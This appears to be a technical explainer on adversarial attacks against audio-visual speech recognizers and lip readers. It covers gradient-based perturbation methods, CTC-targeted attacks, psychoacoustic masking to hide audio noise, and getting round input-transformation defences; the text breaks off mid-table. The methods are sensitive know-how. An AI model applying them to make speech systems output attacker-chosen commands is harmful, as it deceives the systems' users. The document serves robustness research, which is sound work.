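# Adversarial attacks on audio-visual speech recognition through sound or lip video

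## How do machines recognize speech from sound and lips, and what is an adversarial attack?

Audio-visual speech recognition (AVSR) is the automatic transcription of speech from both a sound recording and a video of the speaker's mouth. Lip reading, or visual speech recognition, uses only the video. Engineers add video because background noise, such as a drill, can drown out a voice without affecting the view of the lips. People also use their eyes to help them understand speech. Kim (2025), in *Scalable Frameworks for Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, links AVSR to the McGurk effect, in which a person who hears one syllable while watching lips form another perceives a third.

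An adversarial attack adds a small, deliberately computed change to the sound, the video or both to make the recognizer output wrong words, sometimes ones the attacker chose in advance. If the attacker changes only one input, the other still carries what the speaker said. How much this helps the recognizer recover the correct transcript depends on where and how it combines the two inputs.

### From a clip to a transcript

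The sentence "set blue with H seven again" takes about three seconds to say. *Pay Attention to CTC* (Haliassos, Mira and Petridis, 2026) describes a recognizer, USR 2.0, that can transcribe it from sound, lips or both. Software first steadies the video, crops a 96-by-96-pixel square around the mouth from every frame and converts it to greyscale. At 25 frames per second, three seconds of video give 75 squares, or roughly 690,000 pixel values. The sound goes in as a raw waveform, which at the usual 16,000 samples per second comes to 48,000 numbers. An attacker can alter these pixels and samples.

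Each of the two input streams has its own encoder, a neural network that turns raw numbers into a series of feature vectors, one for each short stretch of speech. Both encoders in USR 2.0 are 18-layer networks of a type common in image recognition. The sound encoder also reduces its output to 25 vectors per second, so that each video frame has a matching sound vector. The model then combines what it has computed from the two streams, a step called fusion. USR 2.0 joins the sound and video vectors for the same moment end to end, which is called concatenation, and uses a learned matrix to bring the result to a standard size. A transformer, a network in which every position can use information from every other, then processes the 75 joint vectors.

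The last stage, the decoder, produces text, and USR 2.0 has two output parts for the purpose. One uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC). It assigns a symbol or a blank to every moment, merges repeats and deletes blanks, so that "s s – e – t t" becomes "set". The probability of a transcript y given the input x is the sum over all symbol paths π that collapse to y:

P(y | x) = Σ over π of Π over t of P(π_t | x)

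The other part is an attention decoder, which writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and conditions each token on the input and on everything it has written so far:

P(y | x) = Π over u of P(y_u | y_1 … y_(u−1), x)

The attention decoder learns which words tend to follow others, while CTC treats each moment's symbol as independent of the rest. USR 2.0 keeps 40 candidate transcripts as it decodes and ranks them by 0.1 times the logarithm of the CTC probability plus 0.9 times the logarithm of the attention probability. Haliassos and colleagues found that attention decoding was more accurate on speech like the training data, while CTC was more robust on unfamiliar speech.

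Simpler recognizers only classify words. Given a clip of one word from a fixed list, they output a probability for each word on the list. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019) attacked a word classifier and a sentence transcriber that share a basic layout, with two encoders whose outputs are concatenated. The two models differ in their loss, the number that training reduces. The word classifier's loss, cross-entropy, is high when the correct word has a low probability. The sentence transcriber's loss is a penalty that grows as the CTC probability described above falls. To force a chosen output, an attacker has to raise one word's score above the rest in the classifier, but has to get a whole sequence right in the transcriber.

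### Word error rate and visemes

The standard score for a transcript is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. *AVSRBench* (Jain and Harte, 2026) gives the example of a sound-only recognizer that transcribed "place blue in b 7 please" as "place blew and be 7 please", with three substitutions in six words, for a WER of 50%. From the lips alone, the same system produced "but it's blue and pizzaval bees", a WER of 100%. WER can exceed 100% because a model can insert any number of extra words.

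Many of the errors in lip reading come from visemes, groups of speech sounds that look alike on the lips. "Pat", "bat" and "mat" all begin with closed lips, so they look the same in a silent video. *The Lipreading Gap* (Jain and Harte, 2026) uses a Microsoft scheme that sorts English sounds into 21 visemes, plus silence. The letters B and P share their mouth shapes when spoken, as do D and T. The surrounding words don't help to tell them apart in a command like "set blue with H seven again", where any letter could replace the H.

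In ordinary sentences, the surrounding words help identify a word, and lip-reading models rely on them heavily. Jain and Harte gave a text-only program the first three sounds of isolated words, with no video, and it identified 41% of the words. The best lip-reading model in the study identified 35%, and human lip readers 17%. The text program had an advantage because it received the true sounds, whereas P and B look the same on camera. But the lip-reading models' errors also correlated more strongly with how rare a word was in the training data than with how hard it was to see (0.35 versus 0.22 on average). When a recognizer's sound is under attack, clean lip video therefore supplies only mouth shapes, and the decoder has to fill in the rest using what it has learned about likely word sequences.

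### Concatenation and attention-based fusion

With concatenation, every layer after the fusion step works on a mixture of both streams. Attention-based fusion keeps the streams apart for longer and lets the decoder look up video features as it writes. Rouditchenko, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Whisper-Flamingo*, built a well-known example on top of Whisper, OpenAI's sound-only recognizer, which had learned from 680,000 hours of audio. They inserted new layers into Whisper's decoder. Each takes the decoder's current state x and the video features v and computes

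x′ = x + tanh(α) · Attn(LN(x), v)

Here LN rescales x, and Attn is an average of the video features, weighted by how well each one matches x. The learned number α acts as a gate that controls how much the video influences the result. It starts at zero, and since tanh(0) = 0, the video has no influence at first. Training then adjusts α to use the video as much as is helpful. Another gated layer of the same form follows.

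Rouditchenko and colleagues compared designs on speech mixed with equally loud babble, the sound of many people talking at once. Whisper alone, after further training on the same kind of talks, had a WER of 12.6%. Adding the video features to the sound features before the encoder lowered it to 10.0%, and the gated attention layers lowered it to 7.0%. However, when Li, Graave and colleagues (2026) trained the gated design themselves in a later paper, *Noise-Robust AV-ASR Using Visual Features Both in the Whisper Encoder and Decoder*, they got 9.53% in babble, slightly worse than their sound-only model at 8.90%. Using the video in both the encoder and the decoder gave 4.07%. How much a recognizer gains from the lips depends at least as much on the training as on the type of fusion.

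Li and colleagues use the name "middle fusion" for attention in the decoder, which Rouditchenko, Thomas and colleagues (2025) call "late fusion" in *mWhisper-Flamingo for Multilingual Audio-Visual Noise-Robust Speech Recognition*. A newer family of recognizers uses a large language model as the decoder. In the versions that *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) covers, Whisper encodes the sound, AV-HuBERT encodes the lip video, and the language model Llama turns the two sets of features into text.

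### Datasets and current error rates

Three collections of English video come up again and again in this field.

- **LRW** (Lip Reading in the Wild) is for word classification. It has 500 words, cut from BBC programmes into clips of 29 frames (1.16 seconds) with the word in the middle. Ma and colleagues count 488,766 training clips and 25,000 test clips, from more than 1,000 speakers.
- **GRID** has 34 speakers who each read 1,000 six-word commands to a camera. Every command follows one pattern: command, colour, preposition, letter, digit, adverb. "Set blue with H seven again" is the example that Delimpasis, Moraiti and colleagues (2026), in *NAVIR*, give. The pattern allows 64,000 sentences.
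- **LRS3** consists of sentences from TED and TEDx talks, with an open vocabulary. It runs to 439 hours, but the test set has only 1,321 utterances and lasts 0.9 hours.

Researchers now compare their best systems on LRS3, and the results are very good. Lin, Petridis and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers*, suspected that these results overstated how well the systems would work on other data. They built a new test set from YouTube videos and matched it to LRS3 in seven respects, including head pose, noise level and clip length. The table compares results on the new test set, LRS3 and GRID. None of the recognizers in the table had trained on GRID.

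| Test speech | Recognizer | Lips alone | Sound alone | Both | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRS3 | USR 2.0 | 17.6% | 0.9% | 0.8% | Haliassos and colleagues |
| LRS3 | Auto-AVSR | 19.1% | 0.99% | 0.95% | Lin and colleagues |
| LRS3 | Llama-AVSR | 24.0% | 0.81% | 0.77% | Lin and colleagues |
| Matched new set | Auto-AVSR | 45.5% | 16.4% | 14.0% | Lin and colleagues |
| Matched new set | Llama-AVSR | 81.5% | 15.3% | 16.5% | Lin and colleagues |
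| GRID | Auto-AVSR | 66.5% | 12.6% | 21.5% | Jain and Harte |

On LRS3, adding lip video to clean sound improves accuracy by almost nothing. *Adapting Speech Foundation Models for Unified Multimodal Speech Recognition* (2025) has the lowest word error rate (WER) for sound and video together among the recent papers, 0.69%, against 0.84% for sound alone. On other datasets, adding video sometimes increases errors. Llama-AVSR made more errors on the new set with lip video than without it, and on GRID the video raised Auto-AVSR's WER from 12.6% to 21.5%. None of these tests involved an attack, so even clean video can make a recognizer less accurate.

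Error rates vary more for lip reading alone. The best WER on LRS3 is 12.8%, from a system trained on about 100,000 hours of video, and *Learning Visual Speech Representations via Cross-Modal Distillation and Joint Face-Lip Modeling* (2026) comes close with 13.2%. *Candor-LR* (2026) reports that Auto-AVSR's WER rises from 19.1% on LRS3 to 70.5% on natural conversation. Models trained on GRID itself do far better on it than the table shows. Delimpasis and colleagues list lip readers with a WER of 1.83% for speakers who also appear in the training data and about 10% for new speakers. On LRW, *LipGen* (2025) reaches 92.8% accuracy.

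Lip video reduces recognition errors when the audio is noisy. *Attention-Guided Reliability Scaling for Contrastive Decoding in Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) reports word error rates (WER) for Llama-AVSR on LRS3. With noise as strong as the speech, adding lip video lowered the WER from 6.6% to 3.7%. With noise 10 decibels stronger than the speech, it lowered the WER from 75.7% to 23.6%. At 15 decibels, the transcript from sound alone had more errors than there were words spoken, a WER of 103.8%, and adding lip video lowered this to 37.2%.

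### What counts as an adversarial attack

An adversarial perturbation, unlike accidental noise, is a small change that an attacker computes to make a particular model fail. The attacker usually computes it from the model's gradients, which measure how much each input value affects the output. If x is the original input and δ is the perturbation, the attacker submits x + δ to the recognizer f in place of x.

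An untargeted attack succeeds if the output f(x + δ) is wrong in any way, such as "set blue with A seven again" instead of "set blue with H seven again". A targeted attack succeeds only if the output is a word or sentence that the attacker chose, such as "place red by A one soon", one of ten target sentences that Ma and colleagues used. In their fully targeted attacks, the transcript had to match the target exactly, while in their partially targeted attacks it could differ by a WER of up to 50%. Success rates for the two are not comparable, and half of a chosen command may be of little use to an attacker.

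The budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed to any one audio sample or pixel. Ma and colleagues used budgets of 256, 512 or 1,024 for audio samples, which range from −32,768 to 32,767, and 4, 8 or 16 for pixels, which range from 0 to 255. In their word-level attacks, the sound perturbation's peak was 31 to 19 decibels below the speech's peak, or roughly 3% to 11% of its amplitude. They judged the video changes in those attacks invisible at every budget, but the sound changes became more noticeable as the budget grew. A budget for sound therefore has no direct equivalent for video, and budgets that look equal may not hide the changes equally well.

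Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute exactly how each pixel or audio sample affects the output. Ma and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker lacks this access and must either submit inputs and study the outputs, or compute the perturbation on another model and hope it also works on the target. A white-box experiment therefore measures how badly a model can fail against a fully informed attacker, not how likely an outsider is to succeed.

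Tests with ordinary noise, or with video that does not match the sound, can resemble attacks, but nobody has searched for the input that most harms the recognizer's performance. These tests show how well a recognizer works when one stream is poor, but good results in noise are weak evidence of how it would perform under attack.

### Measuring what the clean stream restores

When the attacker changes only one stream, the other is the clean stream. Recovery is the share of the damage from the attacked stream that adding the clean stream undoes:

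recovery = (WER of the attacked stream alone − WER of the fused model under attack) / (WER of the attacked stream alone − WER of the fused model on clean input)

For example, suppose that a sound-only recognizer has a WER of 80% on perturbed sound. A fused model has a WER of 35% when given the same sound and clean lip video, and 2% when both inputs are clean. Recovery is then (80 − 35) / (80 − 2) = 45/78, or about 58%. A recovery of 100% would mean that the fused model performs as well as it does without an attack. Zero would mean that the clean stream made no difference, and a negative value would mean that the fused model did worse than the attacked stream alone. For a word classifier, the share of misclassified clips replaces WER.

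The second, more demanding yardstick is that a fused model under attack should do at least as well as its clean stream alone. The 58% recovery figure doesn't measure this. Suppose, again with an invented number, that a lip reader using only the clean video has a WER of 25%. The fused model's 35% is then worse than ignoring the attacked sound entirely, which would have brought recovery to 55/78, or about 71%.

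Llama-AVSR's results in noise show that a real system can pass one test and fail the other. With noise 15 decibels stronger than the speech, the same formula gives (103.8 − 37.2) / (103.8 − 0.95), or about 65%. Yet lip-only versions of Llama-AVSR have a WER of 24% to 26% on LRS3, depending on who measured it, well below the fused model's 37.2%. The recognizer would apparently have done better without the sound, though the comparison is rough because the lip-only version is a separate model, and these results are for noise, not an attack.

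The second yardstick is much stricter when the attacker changes the video than when the attacker changes the sound. On LRS3, USR 2.0 has a WER of 17.6% from clean lips and 0.9% from clean sound. If an attack raised the WER from the attacked stream alone to 100%, discarding that stream would give a recovery of 83% for attacked sound and 99.9% for attacked video. A recovery of 90% would be excellent after an attack on the sound but poor after an attack on the video, because it would mean a WER of nearly 11% when the sound alone gives 0.9%.

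Both measures also depend on which model the attacker targeted. A perturbation computed against the fused model may harm a sound-only recognizer less than one made for that recognizer, which lowers the starting figure in the formula. If the attacker instead targeted the sound-only recognizer and the researchers then ran the same file through the fused model, the fused model's recovery will tend to look better than it would against an attacker who knew that the model also used lip video.

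## How is a perturbation of sound or lip video computed?

Training a recognizer means calculating how its loss depends on each parameter, then changing the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker can use the same calculation to change the input while keeping the model fixed, as The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* explains. Backpropagation, which computes gradients from the output back through each layer, can continue past the first layer to the pixels and audio samples. It then gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel or sample value increases.

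An untargeted attack uses these numbers to raise the loss of the correct transcript, while a targeted attack uses them to lower the loss of a transcript the attacker chose. Both require differentiating through every step between the raw input and the loss, which can take some engineering. Many recognizers first convert sound into frequency features, so *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) had to differentiate through that conversion too. *Push-Pull* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attacked a system that detects whether a person on screen is talking, and rewrote its feature extraction for the same reason.

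### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed it for images:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, y is the correct answer and ∇ₓJ is the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by exactly the budget ε, up or down. With a budget of 4, a pixel at 130 becomes 126 or 134. For a targeted attack, the plus becomes a minus and the chosen answer replaces y.

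Changes this small matter because they add up across many inputs. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of n inputs by a weight and adding the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every change raises the score, by a total of ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Three seconds of sound contain 48,000 samples. If all the weights were equally large, changes with the right signs would move the score about 219 times as far (the square root of 48,000) as typical changes with random signs.

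Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear over short distances for the method to work, and it reliably fooled a variety of image classifiers. But the gradient describes the loss only near the original input, so it may no longer be accurate after a full-sized step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that works.

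### Taking many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step and recomputed the gradient each time. This is the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x

x_(N+1) = Clip( x_N + α · sign(∇ₓ J(x_N, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than the budget ε. After each step, Clip resets any value that has moved more than ε from the original to that limit, and keeps pixels between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives five steps when ε is 4. With that budget, a pixel that starts at 130 can rise to 134 and stay there, or fall again if the gradient changes sign. On 50,000 test images, the one-step method roughly halved a classifier's accuracy at the smallest budget, but larger budgets reduced it little further until they reached 32. Repeated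 steps fooled the classifier more often, with finer changes.

Projected gradient descent is nearly the same procedure with a random starting point inside the budget. "Projection" means moving the perturbation back to the nearest point the budget allows. If the budget limits each value, projection is the clipping described above. Some attackers instead limit the perturbation's overall size, and projection then scales the whole perturbation down by the same factor. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered closely. They conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not find a perturbation much worse for the model. Their experiments used small image classifiers, so the conjecture may not carry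 over to sentence recognizers.

The choice of algorithm can greatly change the result. In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, Tian and Xu (2021) tested a network that names the musical instrument in a video, a different task from speech recognition. When they attacked only the sound, accuracy fell from 88% to 50% with the one-step method and to 13% with projected gradient descent. A variant with momentum, which carries over part of each step's direction into the next, lowered it to 7%. Testing only the one-step method would have greatly overestimated how much the clean video protected the network.

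### The CTC loss and its alignments

These methods suit word classifiers, whose loss depends on a single label. For a sentence, the attacker needs a loss for a whole transcript, and in many recognizers the CTC loss serves this purpose. For a target text t, it is the negative logarithm of the CTC probability:

CTC loss = −log P(t | x)

As before, P(t | x) is a sum over every alignment, meaning every symbol path π that collapses to t. The path's symbol at frame i is π_i. Over three frames, the word "at" has five alignments: "a a t", "a t t", "– a t", "a – t" and "a t –". A doubled letter needs a blank between its two copies, because "s o o n" collapses to "son".

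The number of alignments grows very fast with the number of frames. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) gives the count for U characters without doubled letters over T frames as the number of ways to choose T − U items from T + U. "Set blue with H seven again" has 27 characters, including spaces, so it has about 3 × 10²⁹ alignments if a recognizer spells it out over 75 video frames.

No computer could add these up one by one. However, two alignments that have produced the same part of the text by the same frame can share the rest of the calculation. The algorithm writes the text with a blank before, between and after its characters, which makes 55 positions here, and fills in a table of 55 positions by 75 frames. Each entry is the total probability of reaching position s at frame i:

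A(s, i) = [A(s, i−1) + A(s−1, i−1) + A(s−2, i−1)] · P(z_s at frame i)

Here z_s is the symbol at position s. The three terms correspond to staying at the same position, advancing by one, and skipping a blank. The third term is omitted when z_s is a blank or repeats the previous letter. The calculation needs only 4,125 entries, and because it consists of sums and products, backpropagation can carry gradients through it to the video pixels and audio samples.

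A transcript is harder to control than a single label because every character has to be right. If, hypothetically, a perturbation gets each of 27 characters right with 95% probability, independently of the others, it gets the whole command right only 25% of the time. CTC also limits the transcript's length because it cannot output more characters than there are frames. At 25 frames per second, a lip-reading model that uses CTC can output at most 25 characters per second.

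### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner wanted the quietest perturbation δ that makes a recognizer output a chosen phrase exactly. A transcript either matches the phrase or doesn't, and this gives an optimizer little guidance. They therefore replaced the requirement with the CTC loss:

minimize |δ|² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, t), with δ no louder than τ

The first term is the sum of the squared changes, and c sets how much the phrase matters relative to keeping the changes small. The attack then proceeds as follows:

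1. Set a generous loudness limit τ.
2. Compute the gradient with respect to every sample of δ and adjust them all together, for up to 5,000 rounds.
3. Once the recognizer outputs the target phrase, lower τ and continue from the current δ.
4. Stop when no perturbation under the new limit works, and keep the last one that did.

This white-box attack succeeded every time when tested on DeepSpeech, a sound-only recognizer, with 100 recordings and ten wrong target phrases for each. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 decibels (dB) below the speech's, and 95% of cases fell between 15 and 45 dB below. Computing one perturbation took about an hour on a single graphics card.

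The one-step method could cause an arbitrary mistake but could not make the recognizer output a chosen phrase. When Carlini and Wagner moved the original recording in the direction given by this method, the CTC loss at first fell faster than it did on the way to a known successful example, but then levelled off far too high. They attributed this to the frequency conversion and the many recurrent layers, which make the recognizer highly nonlinear.

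They also found that the CTC loss wastes effort. If the target is "ABCD" and the recognizer already outputs "ABCX", lowering the loss also makes the A more A-like, which adds noise for no benefit. So they took the alignment from a successful first attack, fixed it, and used a loss for each frame that drops to zero once the right character leads:

loss at frame i = max( highest score of any other character − score of π_i , 0 )

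(The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would make the chosen character less likely.) The scores can be probabilities or logits, the raw values from which the network computes probabilities. Each frame also gets its own weight c_i, so that a character that is hard to produce doesn't add noise to the whole recording. This lowered the noise's average peak from −31 to −38 dB, less than half the earlier amplitude. However, the quieter examples work reliably only on a recognizer that takes the most likely symbol at every frame. USR 2.0 instead uses beam search, which keeps many candidate transcripts. With beam search, the output often came closer to the target without matching it.

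Longer target phrases needed more noise, about 0.1 dB for each extra character. Making DeepSpeech transcribe music as a chosen phrase took noise at −20 dB on average, and reaching its maximum of 50 characters per second took −18 dB. Making it output nothing was easiest, at below −45 dB. Removing words takes less noise than creating them. Carlini and Wagner thought this partly explained why longer recordings were easier to redirect, since the attacker can silence the sounds that the target doesn't need.

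The method also works on recognizers that don't use CTC. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked Lingvo, a recognizer with an attention decoder, by replacing the CTC loss with cross-entropy loss. All 1,000 of their examples produced the target sentence, though they chose targets about as long as the original. Recognizers trained on very large datasets are vulnerable too. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) reports targeted and untargeted white-box attacks that fooled Whisper models of every size on a large majority of inputs. These results matter for AVSR because many current systems use attention decoders, and several build on Whisper.

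### One loss and two budgets

With two streams, the attacker still has only one loss, since the model produces only one output. Write x_a and δ_a for the sound and its perturbation, and x_v and δ_v for the video. An untargeted attack then solves

maximize J( F(x_a + δ_a, x_v + δ_v), y ), with |δ_a| ≤ ε_a for every sample and |δ_v| ≤ ε_v for every pixel

Tian and Xu state the problem in this form, and the one-step solution has one line per stream:

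x_a,adv = x_a + ε_a · sign(∇ₓₐ J)

x_v,adv = x_v + ε_v · sign(∇ₓᵥ J)

Both gradients come from the same backward pass. Setting ε_v to zero limits the attack to the sound, and setting ε_a to zero limits it to the video. In either case, the attacker computes the gradient through the fused model with the clean stream present, so the perturbation can offset what the clean stream contributes, which a perturbation computed on a sound-only recognizer could not do.

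Repeated steps have an extra advantage when the attacker changes both sound and video. In a one-step attack, the attacker computes the video gradient using the clean sound, so it doesn't account for the coming change to the sound. Repeated methods recompute both gradients after every step, so each perturbation adapts to the other. Chen and colleagues optimized the two perturbations jointly in this way.

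Taking only the sign of the gradient also uses the full budget for both streams, however little the model relies on one of them. The Carlini and Wagner attack instead penalizes squared changes. If the attacker applied this penalty to both streams at once, the optimizer would mostly change the video, because changing an audio sample by 100 adds 10,000 to the penalty, while changing a pixel by 4 adds only 16. When Ma and colleagues adapted the attack to AVSR, they dropped the penalty and kept a separate limit for each stream, which they tightened over 800 rounds.

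Attackers can also add terms that interfere directly with the fusion step. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that recognize events in videos, and adds two terms so that the perturbations also work on other models. One makes the sound features and video features less alike. The other favours features that stay constant over time, which may work better for a dog barking than for speech, where the sounds change every few frames. *SoundBreak* (2026), which perturbs only the sound input of models that also take video, adds six terms with equal weights. Some of them change how the model divides its attention between sound and images.

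### Decibels and pixel values

Researchers usually give the size of a sound perturbation in decibels relative to the speech:

distortion = 20 · log₁₀( largest change / largest speech sample )

For a budget of 256 and a recording whose loudest sample is about 9,400, the ratio is 0.027, its logarithm is −1.565, and the distortion is about −31 dB. Doubling the budget adds 6 dB. In a quieter recording with a peak of 2,000, the same budget of 256 gives −18 dB, so a fixed budget makes quiet speakers easier to attack and the noise easier to hear.

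Other papers use the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares average power instead of peaks. The two measures can differ a lot because a one-step perturbation is at full strength in every sample, while speech is usually far below its peak. If the typical level of the speech in the example were a tenth of its peak (an assumed figure), the file that measures −31 dB by peaks would have a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 11 dB. *Decoding Deception* (G, Govindarajulu and Shah, 2025) reports signal-to-noise ratios, but it applies some of its budgets to frequency features instead of raw samples, so those budgets limit a different quantity. Its numbers also need caution because it lists the same budget for one recognizer with a ratio of 32 dB in one table and 22 dB in another.

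Whether a pixel budget is larger than an audio budget depends on how they are measured. A pixel budget of 4 is 1.6% of the full range of values, and an audio budget of 256 is 0.4%, so on that scale the video budget is four times larger. But the same audio budget is 2.7% of the peak of the speech, and by that measure the audio budget is larger. A clip also has about 14 times as many pixels as audio samples, so by the linear argument above, the attacker has more small changes to add up in the video.

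Researchers have differed widely in how much they let an attack change the video relative to the sound. Tian and Xu used the same numerical limit for both streams when they attacked both. Chen and colleagues set the video limit at 1,000 times the audio limit, because the largest changes that people don't notice differ so much between the two. A finding that one stream is easier to attack than the other depends partly on these limits.

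The stated budget can also differ from what the attacker really used. In their repeated attack on a word classifier, Ma and colleagues moved each audio sample by 64 per step but took the number of steps from the pixel budget. With few steps, the sound never reached its limit:

| Pixel budget | Steps | Largest possible audio change | Measured audio distortion with a budget of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
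| 4 | 5 | 320 | −29.36 dB |
| 8 | 10 | 640 | −23.34 dB |
| 16 | 20 | 1,024 (clipped from 1,280) | −19.26 dB |

In the first row, the sound budget of 1,024 was actually 320, and raising it from 512 to 1,024 made no difference. Ma and colleagues also report largest measured pixel changes of 1, 2 and 4 for budgets of 4, 8 and 16, but don't explain the factor of four.

### What people can hear and see

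Two perturbations with the same peak can sound very different because a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. If a perturbation has constant strength, a listener may notice a hiss in the pauses between words, where no speech masks it. A much stronger perturbation can go unheard if it is close in time and frequency to a loud vowel.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) applied this to attacks using the hearing thresholds on which MP3 compression relies. Qin and colleagues built it into the loss. They cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (about an eighth of a second) and computed for each frequency k the level θ(k) below which the speech would mask another sound. If p(k) is the level of the perturbation, the new loss is

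loss = recognition loss + α · average over k of max( p(k) − θ(k), 0 )

The second term counts only the part of the perturbation above the masking threshold. Minimizing both terms from scratch was difficult, so Qin and colleagues first found a small perturbation that produced the target sentence, as Carlini and Wagner had. They then removed the limit on its size and reduced only the audible part. They raised α while the attack kept working and lowered it when the attack failed. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) later included the hearing model in the search from the start.

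Qin and colleagues tested the result on 80 people with headphones. Asked whether a single recording contained any noise, listeners said yes for 66% of the examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method, 23% of the masked ones and 19% of the untouched recordings, with no significant difference between the last two. When listeners compared a masked example with its original, they picked the clean version 66% of the time, a little better than chance. Every one of these attacks succeeded, but listeners could clearly hear Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, which the two had expected to be imperceptible if small enough.

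There is much less evidence on whether people notice the changes to lip video. Ma and colleagues report no test with viewers, only their own impression that the changes were invisible in attacks on the word classifier. In attacks on whole sentences, a pixel budget of 16 made the changes very noticeable, especially when the transcript had to match the target exactly, and they left that budget out of those experiments.

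## Can a lip-reading model be fooled through the video?

Lip-reading models can be fooled through the video, at least when they recognize single words. Gupta, Gupta and Rahtu (2021) developed an attack called FATALRead that made word-recognition models misread a speaker's lips. A lip-reading model receives no sound, so it has no other input that could contradict the altered video. This makes lip reading the simplest case for testing whether small pixel changes can alter what a visual encoder computes.

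Lip reading has uses of its own that an attacker might want to disrupt, including visual passwords, biometric identification and the analysis of CCTV footage (Oghbaie, Sabaghi and colleagues, 2021, *Advances and Challenges in Deep Lip Reading*). Someone who wants to keep a filmed conversation private needs only an untargeted attack, since any wrong transcript will do, but getting past a visual password takes a targeted one. Either way, the attacker has to change the video after the camera records it and before the model processes it.

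Gupta and colleagues reported that FATALRead also got past well-known transformation defences. These change the video before it reaches the model, for example by blurring it, compressing it or rounding its pixel values. The changes are meant to destroy the perturbation while keeping the lips readable.

Rounding shows why this is unreliable. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 8, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 4. A pixel at 130 rounds to 128. Lowering it to 126 has no effect, because 126 also rounds to 128, but raising it to 134 makes it round to 136, so the defence doubles the change. An attacker who knows about the defence can choose changes that survive it. Stronger blurring or coarser rounding would remove more of the perturbation, but also more of the fine detail that distinguishes one mouth shape from another.

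### Is a lip reader harder to attack than an image classifier?

Gupta and colleagues argued that lip-reading models are hard to fool through the video because the mouth is a small region and the information about a word is spread over time. Both facts are true, but neither protects a model much against a white-box attacker.

A 96-by-96 crop around the mouth covers 14% of a 256-by-256-pixel frame, and the recognizer discards any change outside it. But the attacker can put the whole perturbation inside the crop and spread it over every frame. An LRW clip of 29 frames has 267,264 greyscale values to change, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 150,528. By the linear argument for why small changes add up, the lip reader is more exposed than the image classifier.

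A small region would be a bigger obstacle if the attacker didn't know exactly where the software would crop. Moving or resizing the crop by a few pixels changes which parts of the network receive the perturbed values. An attacker who perturbs the finished crop avoids this problem, so results from such attacks may overstate what someone could do to the original video.

The argument about time is stronger if the attacker can change only a few frames. Suppose a classifier averages its word scores over 29 frames and the correct word leads by 4 points on average. An attacker who changes every frame has to reduce that lead by a little over 4 points per frame, while one who changes only five frames has to reduce it by more than 23 points in each. But the attacks described so far can change any number of frames, and the gradient covers all of them at once.

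*Combining Residual Networks with LSTMs for Lipreading* (2017) points out that the target words in LRW clips sit inside longer utterances and that the model isn't given their start and end points, so it has to learn which frames matter. Oghbaie and colleagues describe one LRW model that does this explicitly by giving each frame its own weight. An attacker could exploit this by shifting weight from the target word to a neighbouring one, without making any mouth shape look like a different sound. Many lip-reading models also use networks that pass information both forwards and backwards through the clip, so changes before or after a word can affect how the model reads it.

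Attacks on sound suggest that a long input is not a serious obstacle in itself. Speech recognition from sound, like lip-reading, depends on information spread over time, yet every attack Carlini and Wagner made on DeepSpeech succeeded, with recordings more than 99.9% similar to the originals.

Lip-reading models also have a weakness that many image classifiers lack. Words that look alike on the lips can get nearly equal scores on unaltered video, so a small change to the video may be enough to switch the answer. Turning "bat" into "pat" should take a smaller change than turning it into "seven", which involves quite different mouth movements. Most of an untargeted attack's successes can therefore be confusions that the model was already close to making.

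A fair success rate for an attack counts only the clips that the model recognized correctly before the attack. The best LRW accuracy that Oghbaie and colleagues list for lips alone is 88.6%, so even that model misreads about one clip in nine without any attack. If researchers counted every wrong output as a success, an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of 11.4% against that model.

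### Why use logits in the loss?

Gupta and colleagues found that FATALRead succeeded more often when its loss used logits in place of probabilities. The softmax function turns a word classifier's logits, one z for each word, into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_y = exp(z_y) / Σ over j of exp(z_j)

Suppose that an attacker tries to lower the probability of the correct word, y. The gradient of that probability with respect to the word's own logit is

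∂p_y / ∂z_y = p_y · (1 − p_y)

When the model is almost certain, 1 − p_y is close to zero, and so is the gradient. A small drop in the logit barely changes the probability, even though it brings the model closer to a mistake. The cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, has the same problem, because the size of its gradient is 1 − p_y. The logit's gradient with respect to itself is always 1.

| Probability of the correct word | Gradient size, probability | Gradient size, cross-entropy | Gradient size, logit |
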